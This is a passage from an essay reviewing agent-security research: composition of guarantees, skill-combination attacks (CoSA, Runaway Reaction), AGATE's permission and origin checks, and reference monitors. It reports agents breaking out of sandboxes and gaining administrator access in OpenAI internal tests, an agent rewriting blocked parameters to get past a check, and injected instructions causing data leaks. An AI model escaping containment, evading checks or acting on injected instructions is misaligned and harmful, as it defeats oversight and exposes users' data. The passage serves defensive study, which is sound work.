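Replacing a component can also invalidate a proof. Suppose a new version of $B$ always sends $y = 0$. The old version could have behaved the same way, but now $t_B$ equals $z$, so an untrusted input determines a trusted output. McLean shows that properties of this kind are not generally preserved when a new version of a system allows fewer behaviours. An operator who updates a component therefore has to check it again, even if the new version is more predictable.

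An ordinary agent loop has feedback throughout, because each tool's output goes to the model, whose next call determines what the tools return. CaMeL removes much of this feedback by writing the plan before the agent reads anything, but its loop for retrying failed plans brings some of it back. The classical theorems can guide such design choices, but they can't certify a typical agent, because they require an exact description of everything each component might do, and nobody has one for a large language model.

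### A budget that adds up

Differential privacy, the framework for limiting what an output reveals about any one person, is the best-known case in which guarantees for the parts do add up. Let $D$ and $D'$ be two datasets that differ in one person's record. A randomised computation $M$ has a privacy loss of at most $\varepsilon$ if, for every possible output $o$ and every such pair,

$$P[M(D) = o] \le e^{\varepsilon}\, P[M(D') = o]$$

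Suppose an organisation publishes two statistics from the same data, with losses of 0.5 and 0.3. Changing one record can multiply the probability of any value of the first statistic by at most $e^{0.5} \approx 1.65$, and of any value of the second by at most $e^{0.3} \approx 1.35$. The probability of any pair of values can therefore change by a factor of at most $e^{0.5} \times e^{0.3} = e^{0.8} \approx 2.23$, so the total loss is at most 0.8.

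The two losses can be added because both use the same unit and cover the worst case, not an average over tests. Each computation also adds fresh randomness, so its limit still holds after someone has seen the other result. An attack success rate has none of these features. It describes a sample of known attacks, and it can change with what else a component reads, as it did for the evaluator in the experiments by Wu and colleagues.

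Even a valid sum can be too large to be useful. Twenty statistics with a loss of 0.5 each have a total loss of up to 10, which allows probabilities to change by a factor of about 22,000.

PixelDP (Lécuyer et al., 2019) uses differential privacy to certify image classifiers. It treats a small change to an image like a change to one record in a dataset, and adds noise so that the change can multiply or divide each label's expected score by at most $e^{\varepsilon}$. In the simplest version, the change can't alter the winning label if that label's expected score is more than $e^{2\varepsilon}$ times the runner-up's, because the change may lower the winner's score while raising the runner-up's. With $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the winner needs about 2.7 times the runner-up's score.

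PixelDP's certificate covers one classifier. CaMeL, FIDES and Secure-CUA, which are among the most developed agent designs, have no comparable budget for an attacker's total influence across all the agent's inputs. *SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a review of 197 works, lists differential privacy among the defences for teams of agents, but as a way to limit what the agents disclose to one another. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests, as a direction for research, labels that state how much information an output carries from each source.

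### Skills that pass every check and fail together

Many agents can install skills, which are packages of instructions for a type of task, sometimes with code. Scanners usually check each skill separately before anyone installs it. *CoSA* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether skills that had passed such checks could still make an agent break its rules when it used them together.

Zheng and colleagues built 288 office tasks in recruiting, finance, IT and business, and ran them with five models in three agent programs. The agents chose their own skills from a pool of 49 to 73 per field. The researchers then added at most two or three skills to each pool, without changing the existing skills or the agents' permissions. The share of runs that broke a rule rose from 35.0% to 58.5%, with 4,320 runs in each condition. A violation counted only if it had an actual effect, such as restricted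 information reaching an unauthorised destination.

The original pools were already unsafe, and the scanner's severe alerts gave no sign that the additions had made them worse. It raised one high-severity alert for each pool both before and after. Tests in one of the agent programs, OpenClaw, suggest that the content of the new skills mattered, not their number:

| Skills available | Runs that broke a rule |
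|---|---|
| Original pool | 31.9% |
| With randomly chosen ordinary skills added | 26.4% |
| With skills chosen at random from CoSA's candidates | 43.4% |
| With the full CoSA selection | 54.2% |

Zheng and colleagues trace many of the new violations to one skill using another's output for an unauthorised purpose. The output had been passed on without its restrictions. They built a guard that checks these restrictions and the agent's authority before the agent sends data, changes records or runs code. On 72 recruiting tasks with each of the five models, the violation rate fell from 65.3% to 6.7%, while the share of harmless tasks completed barely changed (66.7% to 65.0%).

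Blocking explains only part of that drop. Runs with a violation fell by 211, but the guard blocked risky actions in only 115 runs. In most of the other runs, the agent never produced a risky action. The guard stopped the risky action in 83% of the runs where an agent did produce one.

Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Runaway Reaction*, tested whether pairs of public skills could jointly cause one of eight kinds of harm, such as leaking passwords or damaging files. They selected 560 pairs from 4,000 skills. Three scanners each passed about 98% of the selected skills. When the prompt helped the agent connect the two skills, unmodified pairs caused the intended harm in 27.9% of trials with DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 9.7% with GPT-4o-mini. After an automated process modified both skills, the rates rose to 73.8% and 32.1%, and the scanners still passed at least 92% of the skills on average.

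The attacker in this study picks the skills and writes the agent's task, which the drill seller can't do. The choice of skill pair also mattered a lot. When prompts described only a harmless task, the selected pairs, unmodified, caused harm in 17.0% of trials, compared with 3.1% for random pairs.

Zhou and colleagues also prove that if a combination of skills is safe, each skill in it is safe too, because the combination can do everything that each skill can do alone. Safe skills can still form an unsafe combination, because together they can do things that none of them can do alone.

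### AGATE: checking authority and origin

One response is to check each action using a history of what came before it. *AGATE* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a maintenance guide that tells an agent to copy a "deployment check" value from a local file into an internet address record. Reading the file and writing to the address record are both routine, but the value is a server credential, and an outsider can read the address record.

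Before a tool call, AGATE separately checks whether someone with authority allowed the action and where the data came from. Permission can come only from the operator's settings or from an approval that the agent's host software reports, so a statement in a document that the user has agreed does not count. By default, an approval covers only the exact parameters of the call, lasts 30 minutes and permits three uses. To trace data, AGATE stores short fragments of what the agent reads and looks for them in outgoing calls. Ordinary code makes both decisions, without a language model that an attacker could manipulate.

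Zhang and colleagues tested 12 scenarios with simulated business tools. In one, a memory file falsely stated that the user had approved the permanent deletion of emails. AGATE blocked the agent's call because it detected copied material, but the agent then rewrote the parameters and the next call got through. Paraphrased text can evade this kind of matching, as it can evade PACE's tracking.

In six of 11 harmless file-processing scenarios, AGATE also refused at least one step. Of the eight refusals, five blocked legitimate reuse of a file's contents, two occurred because AGATE confused similar file names, and one correctly applied the operator's rule. Zhang and colleagues did not measure how many of these tasks failed as a result.

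It is hard to tell how much security AGATE adds. In OpenCode, where it could only report problems, agents made the targeted type of call in all 12 business scenarios. In DeepSeek Harness, where it could block calls, agents made that type of call in two scenarios, and one of those calls was legitimate. The two programs differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of blocking.

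AGATE can set a spending limit on each permission, but these limits don't cap the total. If the operator grants two permissions to spend $120 each, the agent may spend $240. Zhang and colleagues also want AGATE to reach the same verdict however an attacker divides a harmful action into steps, but they describe this as a research goal and have not shown that AGATE achieves it.

### Blocking one step does not close every path

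The review by Yang and colleagues follows attacks on teams of agents from entry to harm. In one recurring pattern, outside content enters through one agent, trusted agents pass it on, and an agent with powerful tools acts on it. Each hand-over looks valid to the agents involved, but the violation becomes clear only when someone traces the content's origin and the agents' authority across the whole run.

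Yang and colleagues conclude that "local protection does not imply path closure". A defence that blocks one step protects the final action only if no other route leads to it. In a possible example from AGATE's records, the number of attacks that succeeded through a reading channel rose from three to eight after an operator restricted how an agent could execute commands. This suggests that attacks moved to another route, but doesn't prove it, because the two counts don't come from matched tests.

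Closing a path also doesn't undo the influence an attacker has already gained through it. If the marketplace removes the drill seller's listing, a note the agent wrote about the listing may still influence next month's purchase. Copied files, delegated permissions and newly created agents can preserve an attacker's influence too. In the works that Yang and colleagues reviewed, researchers tested recovery from attacks less directly than prevention.

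A team of agents can fail for reasons other than the combination. A comparison with a single agent would have made sense in 21 of the evaluations that Yang and colleagues examined, but only six included one. The other 15 show that the attacks worked, but not whether they would have worked equally well on one agent.

### Treating the model as an untrusted part

A designer who can't prove much about the model can try to make the agent's security independent of it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that an agent should treat its model as an operating system treats a program it doesn't trust. The model may request anything, but a separate program, the reference monitor, checks each request against an explicit policy before allowing it. The guarantee depends on the policy, the monitor and the software beneath them, and it holds for any model. As with the policies in *AgentKernel*, adding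 a restriction never permits what an earlier one forbade, provided the monitor works correctly and the policy's terms keep their meaning.

In *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026) similarly warn that safe components may interact unsafely when a model chains them together, and recommend fixed controls outside the model wherever a rule can be stated precisely. They still consider model training and filters useful because these can reduce the number of attacks that reach those controls.

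A common objection is that a capable enough model will find a way around any monitor. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* discusses an incident in which OpenAI's agents, running in internal tests with some safeguards switched off, broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face and gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster. No outside attacker was directing them. The paper attributes the escape to specific gaps in the containment and argues that it does not show that containment is impossible. But it accepts that such gaps are hard to close when containment depends on large, general-purpose services.

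### What the parts have to provide

These sources suggest that an argument from secure parts to a secure agent must meet three conditions. None of the sources proves that the conditions are sufficient, but for each condition there is a documented failure where it was not met.

**Every route to an action must pass a check.** In the OpenAI incident, the sandboxes blocked direct connections to the internet, but the agents could reach a shared service for downloading software packages, which could make outside requests for them. The agents also used this service to communicate between sandboxes that were supposed to be isolated. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, had a smaller failure. It asked the user before running many commands that could send data out, but its list of exceptions included a network-testing command that could also send data. An attacker's hidden instruction could therefore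 make it leak secrets without asking the user.

**Labels must survive each hand-over.** The violations in *CoSA* occur when a skill's output is passed on without its restrictions, and the rewritten call in *AGATE* shows that a change of wording can remove the evidence of origin. Yang and colleagues find the same loss in teams of agents, where summaries and delegated tasks may no longer show a request's origin or purpose. Giving a model's output the labels of everything it has read avoids this loss, but it causes label creep. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* examines 11 real attacks on agents and finds a failure to control the flow of information in every one.

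**No part may assume what another fails to provide.** The attack on ChatGPT's memory that Dongol modelled is an example of this failure. ChatGPT presumably treated stored memories as trustworthy in later conversations, but the feature that wrote them did not ensure that they were, since a malicious web page or document could cause ChatGPT to store instructions there. The invented components $A$ and $B$ fail for the same reason.

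Voting among agents has a similar weakness. A classical result guarantees agreement among the honest members of a group only if fewer than a third of all members are faulty, so a group of seven can tolerate two faulty members but not three. Yang and colleagues point out that some agents can create new agents during a run. The guarantee then depends on the rules for who may join, because an attacker who can add members may exceed the limit without corrupting any of the original seven.

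Reference monitors also rely on a correct policy, which other parts of the system may not provide. Users state tasks in ordinary language, and *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* notes that existing systems usually have a language model translate them into formal rules and don't check the result. If the model leaves out the drill buyer's warranty condition, the monitor will enforce the remaining rules and still allow the wrong purchase.
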